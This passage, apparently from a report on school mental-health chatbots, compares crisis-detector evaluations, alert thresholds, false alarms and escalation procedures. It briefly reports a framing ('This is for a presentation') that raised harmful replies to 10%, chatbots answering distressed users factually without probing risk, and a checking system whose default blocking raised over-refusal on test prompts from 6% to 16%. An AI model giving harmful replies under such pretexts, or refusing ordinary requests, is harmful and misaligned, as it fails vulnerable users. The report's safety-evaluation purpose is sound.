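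In the company's tests, the small model flagged risk about two turns later on average than psychologists reading the same conversations, although the median delay was zero. Two turns may take a minute, or the rest of the evening if the student stops writing.

Scoring a conversation after it ends gives the detector the most context but delays the alert. It also requires a rule for when a conversation has ended, because a student may stop replying without signing off. The software might wait 30 minutes after the last message, in which case a student who stopped writing at 9.20 p.m. would not trigger an alert until 9.50. This method is better suited to checking what the live detector missed.

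None of these choices helps if the girl sends one of her four messages each night and the system assesses each message without the earlier ones. Areias and colleagues scored only single conversations, and they recommend that future systems track risk across repeated conversations. That requires a service to keep some record of what a student wrote on earlier nights, which takes away some of the student's privacy.

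### Tests on single posts and simulated conversations

Detectors are easiest to test on single written posts. CRADLE Bench is a public collection of Reddit posts about mental health, labeled by human annotators. On a subset of these posts, Sword Health's detector had a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 94%. On a set of short prompts from NVIDIA, it had a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 98%. Reddit users often explain their whole problem in one post because strangers will read it, whereas a student may tell a chatbot about hers a little at a time.

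Areias and colleagues therefore turned posts from CRADLE into 200 simulated patients that talked to two chatbots, GPT-5-chat and Qwen3.5-27B, an open model that a clinic could run on its own computers. Five licensed psychologists from outside the company read the resulting 662 conversations, and at least three rated each one. They did not know which conversations had used the safety system. The researchers counted a conversation as risky if any psychologist marked any message in it. By that standard, the detector found 92% of the risky conversations and passed 85% of the safe ones. It did about as well in long conversations as in short ones.

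The psychologists also judged whether the chatbot's response was proportionate to the risk. A proportionate response asked about the danger, offered suitable crisis resources and matched the urgency of what the user had written. With the safety system on, the estimated chance of a proportionate response rose from 28% to 88% for Qwen and from 63% to 89% for GPT-5-chat. The gain for GPT-5-chat is uncertain, plausibly anywhere from 7 to 50 percentage points. Qwen overreacted slightly more often with the system on, and the psychologists did not find that the chatbots became colder.

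This is good evidence that a separate detector can improve a chatbot's replies at a dangerous moment. Areias and colleagues call these replies "escalation", but no human received an alert in their test, so it covers only the first step in getting a person involved. Their simulated patients included people who threatened others but no separate group of people hurt by others, so the test provides little evidence about how the detector would handle a child who discloses abuse. GPT-5-chat both wrote the patients' backstories and checked what the detector flagged, which may have made the task easier than it would be with real people.

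The result for Qwen matters to poorer clinics because they can often afford only open models. However, the system used GPT-5-chat for the second check even when Qwen was the chatbot. A clinic that can run only open models would have to replace GPT-5-chat and test the system again.

VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health) tests chatbots, so a school would use it before buying a product, not to monitor students. Spring Health, an American mental health company, built it and funded the study of its reliability. The test simulates users at different levels of suicide risk. A language model then grades whether the chatbot detected the risk, asked about it, guided the user to human care, was supportive, and kept to the limits of what an AI should do.

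To check the grading, Bentley and colleagues had clinicians from Spring Health grade the same 90 conversations, with three clinicians grading each one. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the clinicians scored 0.77 with one another, and the language model scored 0.81 against the clinicians' majority view. This is strong agreement, but all the clinicians worked for one company and had trained on the same scoring guide, and they still disagreed about a quarter of the time. In the most common kind of disagreement, one clinician considered the chatbot's behaviour best practice and another considered it potentially very harmful.

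The grader missed between 15% and 23% of the failures that the clinicians considered most dangerous, depending on which language model did the grading. These misses matter more to a buyer than the grader's average agreement with the clinicians, and they mean that a good VERA-MH score is not enough to show that a chatbot is safe. Spring Health has changed the test since this study, and the new version needs its own comparison with clinicians.

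A general chatbot that can recognise a crisis may still respond to it badly. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues had three language models sort messages into the six crisis categories. The best model agreed with the human experts slightly more than the experts agreed with one another. When one expert labelled a message an anxiety crisis, another saw no crisis about half the time, so such messages have no agreed label for a detector to match.

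The replies were less reassuring. Users in distress sometimes ask for information instead of saying how they feel. The models were more likely to answer such questions factually, asking little or nothing about the risk, even though they could label the same messages as a crisis. An automated judge rated between about 1% (gpt-5-nano) and 17.5% (grok-4-fast) of replies to messages about self-harm as harmful. These were small or fast models from 2024 and 2025, and all have successors. A school still has a good reason to run a detector separate from the chatbot, so that an alert goes out even when the reply is poor.

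### The audit of 20,000 real conversations

Stamatis and colleagues tested Ash on 20,000 of its conversations with users who had agreed to share their data. Half of the conversations were from September 2025 and half from December. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

Ash has two safeguards. The company trained the chatbot to give crisis resources when it recognises a risk, and a separate classifier monitors the user's messages and displays a banner with crisis resources. For the audit, a language model read each conversation four times and checked for suicidal thoughts or self-injury. In September, one positive reading out of four was enough to flag a conversation. This produced more false flags than the psychologists could keep reviewing, so in December the researchers required three positive readings.

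The judge flagged 800 conversations, and the classifier had already caught 456 of them. Psychologists read the other 344 and confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-injury in 80. The chatbot had given crisis resources in 77 of those 80.

All three failures involved self-injury. In one, the user wrote an ambiguous abbreviation just as the conversation ended. In another, the chatbot persuaded the user to promise to contact a person but gave no hotline number. In the third, it calmed the user's urge to self-harm without mentioning any resources, and the user thanked it. A school would have wanted an alert in all three cases.

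Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.38%, or 3 of the 800 flagged conversations. That denominator makes the system look better than it is, because the psychologists found no risk in 264 of the conversations they read. The chatbot also failed in nearly 4% of the 80 risky conversations that the classifier missed.

The classifier's own record may matter more to a school, because alerts to staff would depend on it. Even if all 456 of its flags were correct, it caught only 85% of the 536 risky conversations. A counsellor who relied on it for alerts would not have heard about at least 80 people.

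The judge could also have missed conversations, which no psychologist would then have read. To check, the researchers drew 600 conversations at random, and clinicians read them without knowing what the software had found. Six contained suicidal thoughts or self-injury. The judge had flagged all six, and the chatbot had given crisis resources in each.

Six cases are too few to prove much, because a system that catches only 60% of risky conversations would still catch all six in about one of every 20 such samples. The researchers calculate that Ash fails to give resources in at most 0.5% of all conversations. Since only about 1% of the sampled conversations contained a risk, a failure rate of 0.5% would mean missing half of the risky ones. Ash's 77 successes out of 80 in the audit make such a high miss rate unlikely, but the random sample alone cannot rule it out. To get a firm figure for sensitivity,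 a school would need clinicians to read thousands of conversations, or a way to find more of the risky ones without relying on the detector under test.

Ash's audit is still more informative than a simulated test, because real users wrote the messages and the researchers looked for failures they had not planned. It does not show whether anyone called a helpline or whether any human learned that a user was in danger.

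### Why accuracy can fall in real use

Published tests can become too easy. Stamatis and colleagues repeated four, and Ash and the general models they tested were nearly perfect on two. Small changes in wording can also make results much worse. On a set of prompts about suicide and self-harm from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, Ash's underlying model gave potentially harmful replies 0.4% of the time. The rate rose to 10% when the user added "This is for a presentation", an excuse a teenager could easily think of. Ash's extra safeguards were switched off in that test, so the complete product might do better.

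Young people often write in ways that test authors do not. "I'm dead" usually means that something is funny, and "unalive" can mean suicide. A twelve-year-old may misspell the important word, answer in emoji or add "jk" to a sentence she meant. Clinicians wrote the conversations that ASTRA read, and VERA-MH had no simulated user under 18. Clinicians rated the communication of VERA-MH's simulated users as only "somewhat realistic" and complained that the users repeated themselves. By the clinicians' ratings, the users were as open or as guarded as their instructions required only 37% of the time. VERA-MH may therefore include too few users who barely hint at what is wrong, the people a detector is most likely to miss.

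Other languages and dialects cause further errors. A detector trained mostly on American English may not recognize the local expression for wanting to disappear, and a translation program may turn it into something harmless. A literal translation can also make an everyday exaggeration look like a threat. Many students switch languages mid-sentence, too. Areias and colleagues gave their simulated patients the demographic profile of Americans with mental health conditions, so a detector that did well in their test still needs another test before a clinic in Nairobi or Lima relies on it.

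Some students will hide their risk from the chatbot because they know an adult may find out, and a detector can't catch what they don't write. Tests on volunteers may understate this problem. Everyone in the Ash audit had agreed to share their conversations with researchers, so they may have been more trusting than other users. Students have a stronger reason to hold back when a school uses the chatbot, because the alert goes to someone they know. If disclosures fall after students learn about the alerts, that doesn't necessarily mean fewer of them are in danger.

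A school can find some of these weaknesses before it opens the service. Staff who know the students could write test messages in local slang and in each language spoken at home. Older students could advise on the slang, but not on the messages about suicide. The test should also include messages that sound alarming but are not. If the detector catches 45 of 50 risky messages, it would probably catch between 78% and 97% of similar messages. Even with a range that wide, a result of 25 out of 50 in one language would be a clear reason not to offer the chatbot in that language yet.

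Risky conversations also tend to be far more common in test sets than in real services. They made up three-quarters of Sword Health's simulated conversations, compared with 1 in 100 in Ash's random sample. As a result, a much larger share of alerts will be false in real use than in testing.

### What human moderators added

At Supportiv, a trained moderator is present in every group chat while a classifier scans the messages. Moderators see the classifier's flags but can also act without them. Shukla and colleagues, all current or former employees of the company, compared the moderators with the classifier across about 169,000 chats from 2024. Among users who disclosed suicidal thoughts and gave their age, half were about 19 or younger, so the service is more like one in a school than you might expect from its adult customers.

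| | Moderator found suicidal thoughts | Moderator did not |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier raised a flag | 12,602 | 14,735 |
| Classifier raised no flag | 1,799 | 140,666 |

Judged against the moderators' decisions, the classifier had a sensitivity of 87.5% and a specificity of 90.5%. It missed 1,799 cases, or one in eight of those the moderators identified, and the moderators rejected more than half of its flags. Shukla and colleagues conclude that the software did not disregard suicidal users, which is hard to reconcile with the 1,799 missed cases.

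The classifier's main advantage was speed. It flagged the danger before the moderator acted in 81% of the cases that moderators classified as active suicidal ideation and 78% of those they classified as passive. In the active cases, the moderator began the safety questions an average of 71 seconds after the flag, a short delay given that moderators had to read the conversation and type the question in that time.

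Moderators asked users directly, "Do you want to kill yourself right now?" If the answer was unclear, they asked whether the user could stay safe for the next 24 hours. In 5,472 (38%) of the 14,401 cases that moderators identified, the user answered yes or could not confirm that they were safe. Supportiv classified the rest as passive ideation. That label is broader than usual, because someone who often thinks about suicide but does not intend to act right away could truthfully answer no. A school that used the same question would still need a person to follow up with users who answered no.

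The comparison probably makes the classifier look better at finding cases than it would be alone. Moderators saw its flags and may have missed some dangers without them, and the table counts any danger that both missed as a correct decision not to flag. On the other hand, if a busy moderator wrongly dismissed a flag, the table counts it as a false alarm. A second language model checked the classifications, and its results rarely differed from the moderators' judgments, but it may make some of the same errors as the classifier.

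School chatbots normally have no moderator in the conversation. If one had used the same classifier with the same users, nobody would have noticed the 1,799 missed cases at the time, and school staff would have had to sort through 27,337 flags in a year, about 75 a day.

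## Setting the alert threshold

Most detectors estimate the risk in each conversation, and the system alerts a counsellor when the estimate passes the alert threshold. A lower threshold catches more of the students who need a counsellor, but it also produces more false alerts. Moving the threshold changes the balance between missed students and false alerts, but it doesn't make the detector better at telling which students need help.

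### Why most alerts are false when danger is rare

In a hypothetical school district, students have 4,000 conversations a month with a chatbot, and 40 of these (1%) need a human. A detector with 95% sensitivity and 98% specificity raises alerts for 38 of the 40 and misses two. It also raises false alerts for 2% of the other 3,960 conversations, or about 79. Staff receive 117 alerts, and about 32% of them are correct.

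The general formula is:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Prevalence is the share of all conversations that need a human. The numerator is true alerts as a share of all conversations, and the denominator adds the false alerts. For the district, the result is 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.0198), so 32% of alerts are true. The table shows how this percentage changes with a more specific detector, and with the original detector where fewer conversations need a human.

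| Specificity | Prevalence | True alerts | Misses | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 1% | 38 | 2 | 79 | 32% |
| 99.5% | 1% | 38 | 2 | 20 | 66% |
| 98% | 0.1% | About 4 | Fewer than 1 | 80 | Under 5% |

An extra 1.5 percentage points of specificity doubles the share of correct alerts. Perfect sensitivity would raise it only from 32% to 34%.

Vendors and researchers often quote the share of alerts that were correct in a test with many high-risk cases. *Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions* (2026) reports that 96% of a support chatbot's crisis interventions were correct, and presents this as protection against alert fatigue, the tendency to stop paying attention after many false alerts. The chatbot caught 81% of 938 high-risk samples and reacted wrongly to 3% of normal ones. Those figures imply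 that the test had about as many high-risk samples as normal ones. If only 1% of samples were high-risk, about 21% of the interventions would be correct at the same error rates.

Specificity can also fall when the messages change. Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, tested a crisis filter made by Verily, the health technology company where most of them work. On 1,800 simulated messages that Verily had created, the filter's specificity was 99.2%. On 794 messages from an NVIDIA dataset, it was 85.9%. The researchers calculate that at 1% prevalence, 56% of alerts would be correct based on the Verily results and 7% based on the NVIDIA results. In the invented district, the filter would send about 32 false alerts a month at the Verily specificity and about 560 at the NVIDIA specificity.

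A detector that rarely raises alerts can also have a high share of correct ones. At the same prevalence, 81% of the alerts that OpenAI's general moderation filter raised on Verily's messages would have been correct, but the filter missed 58% of the crises.

Both of Verily's tests scored single messages. If each harmless message has a 0.8% chance of triggering a false alert, a harmless conversation of 20 messages has about a 15% chance of triggering at least one, assuming the errors are independent. A school should therefore ask the vendor for specificity per conversation.

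The school also has to define a correct alert, which should mean that the conversation needed a human, even if the student would not have attempted suicide. *Suicide risk assessment* models predictions for patients who have just left a psychiatric hospital, a group at unusually high risk. Predicting who will die by suicide within a year produces about 77 false positives for every correct prediction. Predicting who will die within a day produces at least 4,600, because far fewer people die in a day than in a year. No threshold can make a system reliable at predicting who will die tonight. But an alert about a girl who writes that she does not want to be alive is correct, because she needs a human whether or not she would have harmed herself.

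### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

Suppose the detector estimates a probability *p* that a conversation needs a human. If the system raises an alert, the alert is false with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C(false alarm). If the system stays silent, the expected cost is *p* × C(miss). It should raise an alert when silence would cost more:

*p* × C(miss) > (1 − *p*) × C(false alarm)

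Rearranging gives the threshold:

*p* > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the alert threshold is a probability of 1/21, or about 5%. An alert at that threshold would be false 20 times in 21, and sending it would be no worse on average than staying silent. Alerts further above the threshold are correct more often.

C(miss) should include only harm that a response could have prevented. If nobody reads alerts until Monday, an alert on Friday night prevents little harm, and lowering the threshold will not change that.

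A cheap response can be worthwhile even when most alerts are false. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* describes an economic evaluation of software that predicts suicide attempts among American primary care patients. At a specificity of 95%, a safety plan and phone calls would be cost-effective if as few as 0.8% of the flagged patients went on to attempt suicide. For cognitive behavioural therapy, which takes much more staff time, the minimum would be 1.7%. A school cannot adopt these figures as targets because they refer to later suicide attempts, not to conversations that need a human.

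The rule assumes that the estimates are calibrated, meaning that about 1 in 20 of the conversations scored at 5% really do need a human. Many detectors fail this test. A school can avoid the problem by having clinicians label a sample of conversations and counting the mistakes at several thresholds. These are invented results for the same detector in the same district, with each miss counted as 20 false alarms:

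| Threshold | Misses | False alerts | Total cost, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 396 | 416 |
| Middle | 2 | 79 | 119 |
| High | 10 | 20 | 220 |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches eight more students and adds 59 false alerts, or about seven per additional student. Lowering it from middle to low catches one more student and adds 317 false alerts. People who would never assign a numerical value to a missed disclosure may still be able to say which of these trade-offs they would accept.

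An alert threshold works only if the scores rise with the danger. A study led by researchers at Mount Sinai in New York found that OpenAI's ChatGPT Health triggered its suicide-crisis alerts inconsistently when users described specific plans for self-harm, according to *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026).

Replacing the underlying model can also change the number of alerts, even if the settings stay the same. In *aipsy-judge* (2026), three language models checked the same 3,000 items for crises. Claude flagged 16.2% of them, Gemini 12.0% and GPT-5 10.7%. A vendor that switched from GPT-5 to Claude would therefore raise about 50% more alerts. A school should require notice and a new test before a vendor changes models.

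### Who should set the weights

The ratio of 20 to 1 comes from Cerebral, an American telehealth company. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company surveyed six of its clinicians, business leaders and data scientists. Each said how many harmless messages they would review by hand to avoid missing one real crisis, and the group discussed the answers and agreed on 20. The survey included no patients, and the only drawback of a false alarm in its question was the reviewer's time.

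In a school, a false alert affects other people too. It may take up the counsellor's evening, frighten a parent and lead the student to stop confiding in anyone. These harms barely affect the vendor, but it could face a lawsuit over a missed case, so a vendor that sets the threshold alone has a reason to set it low. The district should decide with its counsellors, parents and some older students, and it could ask each group Cerebral's question separately.

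Clinicians may choose caution even when they know its drawbacks. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) describes software that applies clinicians' rules to a chatbot's replies and, by default, blocks a reply when it is uncertain. On prompts designed to expose excessive caution, a revision of the software raised the share of blocked replies from 6% to 16%, partly because of this default. After the researchers told them about this drawback, the clinicians agreed to keep the default.

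Whoever sets the threshold, the people who answer the alerts should know its consequences beforehand. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) recommends giving helpline staff an estimate of the extra reviews per week before a tool goes live. In the invented district, that estimate would be about 27 alerts a week.

The harm from a false alarm depends mostly on the response it triggers. A counsellor who asks a student whether she meant what she wrote causes her a few awkward minutes. A police visit to her home may terrify her and her family, and can turn dangerous. The American Academy of Pediatrics warns that alerts from school monitoring software may lead to contact with law enforcement that has lasting consequences, and that students of colour already face disproportionate discipline.

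The threshold is about 5% if a false alarm that leads a counsellor to question the student is one-twentieth as bad as a miss, but it rises to 20% if the false alarm brings police and is a quarter as bad as a miss. A school does better to keep the police out of the automatic response, so that a person speaks to the student or her family first and the decision to call the police depends on what they say.

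### Sorting alerts into tiers

Some responses are more burdensome than others, so a system can use several thresholds instead of one. The resulting tiers should also reflect how soon someone must act.

| Tier | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | A student writes that she has pills and will take them tonight | The clinician on duty phones at once |
| Same day | A student describes months of skipped meals | A counsellor speaks to her that day |
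| Weekly review | A student makes a vague remark about not mattering | A counsellor reads the conversation with others like it |

Suppose 15 of the district's 117 alerts are urgent. The clinician on duty then gets one urgent alert every two days, instead of about four alerts of all kinds a day. The weekly review can also include conversations that score too low for an immediate alert. If it includes 60 of these a month, a counsellor may find one of the two students the system would otherwise miss, though possibly several days late.

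Grow Therapy, an American company that connects patients with therapists, offers its clients a chatbot whose response depends on the level of concern. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. At lower levels, the chatbot checks on the client's safety and offers resources. At higher levels, the system pauses the conversation, displays a crisis line and notifies the client's therapist, who decides whether to restore access. A false alarm at these higher levels therefore interrupts someone who came for support and may be upset.

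Clinicians who reviewed the conversations found that the system was unnecessarily sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources. The company adjusted its thresholds and says the change reduced unnecessary interruptions without weakening detection. Scult and colleagues, three of whom work for Grow Therapy, give no rates to support this claim, although the chatbot had handled more than 350,000 conversations.

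A system with tiers can notice a disclosure and still put it in the wrong tier. Alongside's "Risk Level: None" label was one example. The middle tier may be the hardest to get right. In *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026), language models sorted patients' questions into self-care, urgent review by a clinician, and emergency referral. Agreement between two models was relatively reliable for self-care but not for urgent review. The paper recommends that a human check every urgent or emergency label and every case in which the models disagree. A school could also put doubtful cases in the more urgent of two tiers and have a counsellor read a sample of cases from the lowest tier.

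School monitoring products also use tiers. GoGuardian's Beacon sorts suicide and self-harm alerts into five categories. On its most expensive plan, a trained specialist reviews alerts about active planning and phones the school. An alert about a girl who has written only that she does not want to be alive might fall into a lower category, and then nobody would phone.

### Cerebral's crisis-message system

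Cerebral's patients message their care team by chat about appointments, medication and anything else, so a crisis message can wait behind routine ones. In 2022, the company began using a detector that looked for suicidal thoughts, thoughts of killing someone else, domestic violence and self-injury.

Every ten minutes, the system collected new messages and kept those that contained at least one of about 275 words and phrases, such as "hopelessness". A logistic regression, a simple statistical model that turns patterns of words into a probability, then scored these messages. The system posted those that scored above the threshold to a channel where crisis specialists read them, opened the patient's record if necessary and marked each alert as appropriate or not.

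In October 2022, patients sent 102,471 messages, of which about 1 in 180 indicated a crisis. The word filter removed 90% of the messages, and about 1 in 19 of the rest indicated a crisis. Because crises were much more common among the messages that reached the second stage, a fairly simple model could do well there. The whole system had a sensitivity of 98%, and 66% of its alerts were correct. That implies roughly 820 alerts in the month, about 280 of them false. The paper's headline specificity of 97% applies only to the second stage. For the whole system, daily specificity was between 99.4% and 99.9%.

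Cerebral weighted a missed crisis 20 times as heavily as a false alarm. With well-calibrated estimates, that ratio would give a threshold of 4.8%, but the company used 1%. It had chosen the threshold with the lowest weighted total of errors in its data, and the model's estimates were not well calibrated. Nearly a third of the model's training messages were crises, compared with about 0.5% of the messages it handled in use.

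The sensitivity figure may be too high, because staff recorded a missed crisis only if somebody else at the company noticed the message and passed it on. Swaminathan and colleagues assumed that all other unflagged messages were harmless. They also give two different counts of the crises discarded by the word filter, which lacked phrases such as "tired of being alive". The count is 28 in a table and 4 in the analysis of failures. If 28 is right, sensitivity was at most 95%.

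Before it introduced the system, Cerebral took more than nine hours on average to respond to chat messages. Afterwards, the median time from a crisis alert's original message to its review by a specialist was 8 to 13 minutes, depending on the day. The improvement is probably large, although the two figures are not directly comparable because a few messages left for days can raise an average. Specialists typically reviewed an alert within a minute of it appearing, so most of the remaining delay came before it reached them. The 8 to 13 minutes covers only the time until a specialist had judged the message, and excludes any further time needed to reach the patient.

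Cerebral also had a dedicated crisis team, which few schools have. Results were similar for its patients aged 18 to 21, with 70% of alerts correct. But it had no patients under 18, so the study cannot show how the system would handle a twelve-year-old's messages.

In an earlier test on 481 selected messages, only 35% of alerts were correct, even though a third of the messages were crises. Many of the non-crisis messages came from patients within days of a crisis and were hard to distinguish from crisis messages. A test can therefore make a detector look worse than it is, as well as better.

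### What later systems have shown

Two later studies allow a rough comparison on real conversations: the audit of the chatbot Ash and Supportiv's comparison of its classifier with human moderators.

| System | Share that needed a human | Specificity | Share of alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebral's patient messages | 0.5% | About 99.7% | 66% |
| The language model that audited Ash | 1.0% | 99.2% | 55% |
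| Supportiv's group chats | 8.5% | 90.5% | 46% |

Supportiv had by far the highest prevalence but the lowest share of correct alerts, because its classifier's specificity was much lower. The studies counted different things, so the table can't be used to rank the systems. The figure for Ash also rests on only 11 flags in the random sample, 6 of which clinicians confirmed, so the true share could be anywhere between about 23% and 83%.

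The Ash audit also shows how the threshold affects workload. September's rule flagged a conversation if at least one of four readings was positive, and it flagged 576 of 10,000 conversations. December's rule required three positive readings and would have flagged only 258 of those 576. Stamatis and colleagues found no case among the other 318 in which Ash had failed to give crisis resources to a user at risk. That supports the stricter rule for auditing Ash's replies, but a school that wants to alert a counsellor would also need to know in how many of those 318 conversations the user had disclosed something serious.

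### False alarms in school monitoring software

Companies that sell monitoring software to schools seldom publish their false-alarm rates. The best-documented figure comes from Lawrence, Kansas, where Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including more than 200 triggered by homework, according to an Associated Press analysis of public records, published in Colorado Politics as *Students have been called to the office — and even arrested* (2025). By their judgment, a little over a third of the roughly 120 alerts a month were correct, which is close to the invented district. The officials may have dismissed some real dangers, and the records don't cover what Gaggle missed.

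Some of the false alarms were upsetting. In an account in the AI Incident Database, a student said that security guards took her out of class for questioning. She had recently uploaded a photography portfolio, and she concluded that a portrait of two girls in tank tops had been flagged. By October 2025 the district had replaced Gaggle with another monitoring product without a board vote (Lawrence Journal-World, *School district replaces Gaggle with new monitoring software without board vote*, 2025).

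Gaggle's national figures do not include a false-alarm rate. According to News From The States, the company claims to have scanned 28 billion items and flagged 162 million for review, and to have saved an estimated 5,790 lives between 2018 and 2023. That is about 28,000 flagged items for each life it claims to have saved, but most flags may never have reached a school. The EFF, a digital rights group, calls the measures behind the claim shaky and notes that Gaggle designed them.

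No comparable public figure seems to exist for Beacon. GoGuardian (2025) says that an upgraded model reduces false positives but does not give a rate. *A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends* compared 65 American counties that used Beacon over a sustained period with 1,236 that did not. In 2021 and 2022, the youth suicide rate was 26.4% lower in the Beacon counties. The study did not measure how many alerts were correct, and counties that buy Beacon may differ from others in ways that affect suicide rates.

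These figures apply only partly to chatbots. Gaggle scans homework, photographs and emails, most of which have nothing to do with how a student feels. A text chatbot would not have flagged the portrait, and it can ask a student what she meant before anyone else gets involved. Students also bring their troubles to a chatbot, so a larger share of their messages probably needs a human, which raises the share of correct alerts. But a chatbot also attracts dark jokes and pranks like those Brittani Phillips has to investigate. The harm from a heavy-handed response applies more directly. If security guards question a student over a harmless message, she may be just as shaken if she sent it to a chatbot, and she may never confide in it again.

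## Notifying the responsible clinician

When a student messages the chatbot at 9 p.m., the counsellor may have her phone on silent. The school has to decide in advance whom the system will contact, in what order, and how long it will wait for each person to reply.

### The procedure in order

This is one workable procedure for an urgent alert. Same-day and weekly alerts can go to an ordinary work inbox.

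1. The system alerts one named person, the clinician on duty that night. If it alerts "the counselling team", each member can assume that somebody else is dealing with it.
2. It phones her, repeatedly if necessary, and also sends a text. She sets her phone to let calls from that number ring even in silent mode.
3. The text contains a link but not the student's name, because other people may see her screen. She logs in to read the details.
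4. She claims the alert by pressing a button. The system records her name and the time, and shows the claim to everyone else who could have taken it. Merely opening the alert does not count, since she might read it and then lose her signal.
5. If she has not claimed it within five minutes, the system phones a second person, and five minutes later a third. The third should work somewhere other than the school, perhaps at a regional crisis service that has agreed to take these alerts, so that a school holiday can't remove all three at once.
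6. Whoever claims the alert records when she first reaches the student or an adult who is with her. If she has recorded nothing after 15 minutes, the alert reopens and the next person joins in.

The time limits are suggestions. Sonar's staff phoned a guardian and the school within 15 minutes in simulated crises, so a staffed service can meet the limits, but a school that relies on one counsellor may not be able to.

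If each of the three people has a 70% chance of answering within five minutes, and their failures are independent, someone will claim about 97% of alerts within 15 minutes. The figure would be lower on the last night of term, for example, because all three might be at the same party.

Until someone claims the alert, the chatbot can honestly tell the girl that it is trying to reach someone, but it should not say that someone is coming.

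### Three routes to a person

| Route | Speed | False alarms | Local knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the school counsellor's phone | Immediate, if she looks at it | She investigates all of them | She knows the student and often the family |
| To an outside clinician, who filters | Slower by the length of the review | The school gets fewer | The reviewer knows only what the student typed |
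| To a shared crisis team with a common channel | Fast while someone is watching the channel | The team deals with them | The team may have records but seldom knows the person |

#### The school counsellor's phone

Brittani Phillips's evening alert in Putnam County, Florida, took this route, and it seems to have worked. The boy is now in ninth grade, and Phillips told EdSurge that she thinks the episode built trust between her and his family. A stranger at a call centre could have asked the mother the same questions, but would not have been at school afterwards to see how he was doing.

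She had counted 19 severe alerts by February, only about three a month, but she could not predict which evenings they would come. To answer all of them promptly, one person would have to stay reachable and sober every night of the school year, have somewhere private to talk, and still be at work the next morning.

She also could not leave a likely prank until Monday, because one of the false claims boys have typed to test her is that an uncle touches them.

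The arrangement also does not scale. At the alert rate among her school's 393 active users, a district with 4,000 would get about 190 severe alerts in the same period, or roughly one a day, too many for one counsellor to answer in her free time.

#### An outside clinician who filters

*A Digital Mental Health Solution to Improve Social, Emotional, and Learning Skills* (Taylor, Garchitorena et al., 2024) sets out a plan for three Florida schools to use Neolth, a self-help app for students aged 11 and over. Neolth's software flags students who show signs of depression or self-harm, and clinicians on the study team review each flag. If they judge that a student needs help, they notify the school under its own crisis protocol, and school staff check in with the student. The target is to notify the school within about 30 minutes of the software's flag, but the researchers have not reported how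 long this takes in practice.

Filtering alerts could save a school a lot of work. The hypothetical district in the previous section gets 117 alerts a month, of which 38 are correct. Suppose an outside clinician dismisses 80% of the false alerts and wrongly dismisses 5% of the correct ones. The school would then get about 52 alerts, with 69% correct, up from 32%. But it would miss about two more students a month, and the rest would wait up to half an hour longer.

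A half-hour delay for review is acceptable for a student who has been skipping meals for months, but not for one who has pills in her hand. A district can get most of the benefit of review by sending urgent alerts to the school and the reviewer at the same time, and having the reviewer filter only the non-urgent ones.

Taylor and colleagues write that the 30-minute target would let school staff intervene immediately, which holds during school hours. At night, the reviewer's message would join the other messages on the counsellor's phone, if the school has a counsellor. The researchers found that many of the schools had no dedicated mental health professional, and that the more rural ones also had few clinicians nearby. In such a school, the reviewer may be the only trained person who sees the alert, which makes the review more valuable, but she has nobody qualified to pass the alert to. The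 reviewers are part of the study, so a school that wants to copy the arrangement has to work out who would review the alerts.

In one case described in the protocol, Neolth flagged signs of bullying and depression in a student who faced possible expulsion for poor attendance. The school dealt with the bullying and put the student in touch with a therapist. Even a remote reviewer who spotted the depression could not have stopped the bullying. The account comes from the research team, and a single success cannot show how often the route works.

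#### A shared team and a common channel

Crisis specialists at the telehealth company Cerebral receive alerts in a shared channel on Slack, a workplace messaging program. Each alert shows the patient's message, the time she sent it and a link to her medical record. Any specialist in the channel can take the alert.

The specialists typically respond within a minute, which no counsellor with one phone could match. But a detector that runs every ten minutes adds an average wait of five minutes, so running it every minute would save more time than getting the specialists to respond faster.

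Swaminathan and colleagues also cite Crisis Text Line, an American text-message helpline. It used a similar model to move high-risk texters up its queue, and their median wait fell from eight minutes to three. A quarter of them still waited more than 11 minutes.

The buttons on Cerebral's alerts record whether an alert was appropriate but don't record who has taken it. Two specialists could open the same record at once, or one could mark an alert appropriate and be called away before contacting the patient. Colleagues at Cerebral would probably notice, because trained people watch the channel all day. A school that copies these alerts should add a button for claiming an alert and a field for the time of first contact.

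A shared channel also needs enough alerts that people keep checking it. Cerebral's carried about 26 a day. Five counsellors sharing a channel with three severe alerts a month would soon stop checking it, so a small school would need to share a channel with other schools or have the system phone someone as well.

### Response times on a youth forum

The best evidence that sorting messages speeds up human replies predates today's chatbots. ReachOut.com, an Australian mental health service, runs a peer-support forum for people aged 14 to 25, moderated by staff and trained volunteers. Milne, McCabe and Calvo (2019), in *Improving Moderator Responsiveness in Online Peer Support Through Automated Triage*, gave the moderators software that labelled each new message green, amber, red or crisis. Every message above green went onto a to-do list beside the forum and stayed there if no moderator had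 replied.

The researchers compared four years before the launch with two later periods. In the first, which lasted almost four months, moderators had the software but no guidance on using it. The second began with a detailed training session and lasted almost 11 months.

| | Before launch | After launch | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time to reply to a crisis message | 2 h 23 min | 47 min | 29 min |
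| Crisis messages that got a moderator's reply | 80.6% | 81.1% | 81.6% |
| Median time to reply to a red message | 2 h 10 min | 42 min | 26 min |
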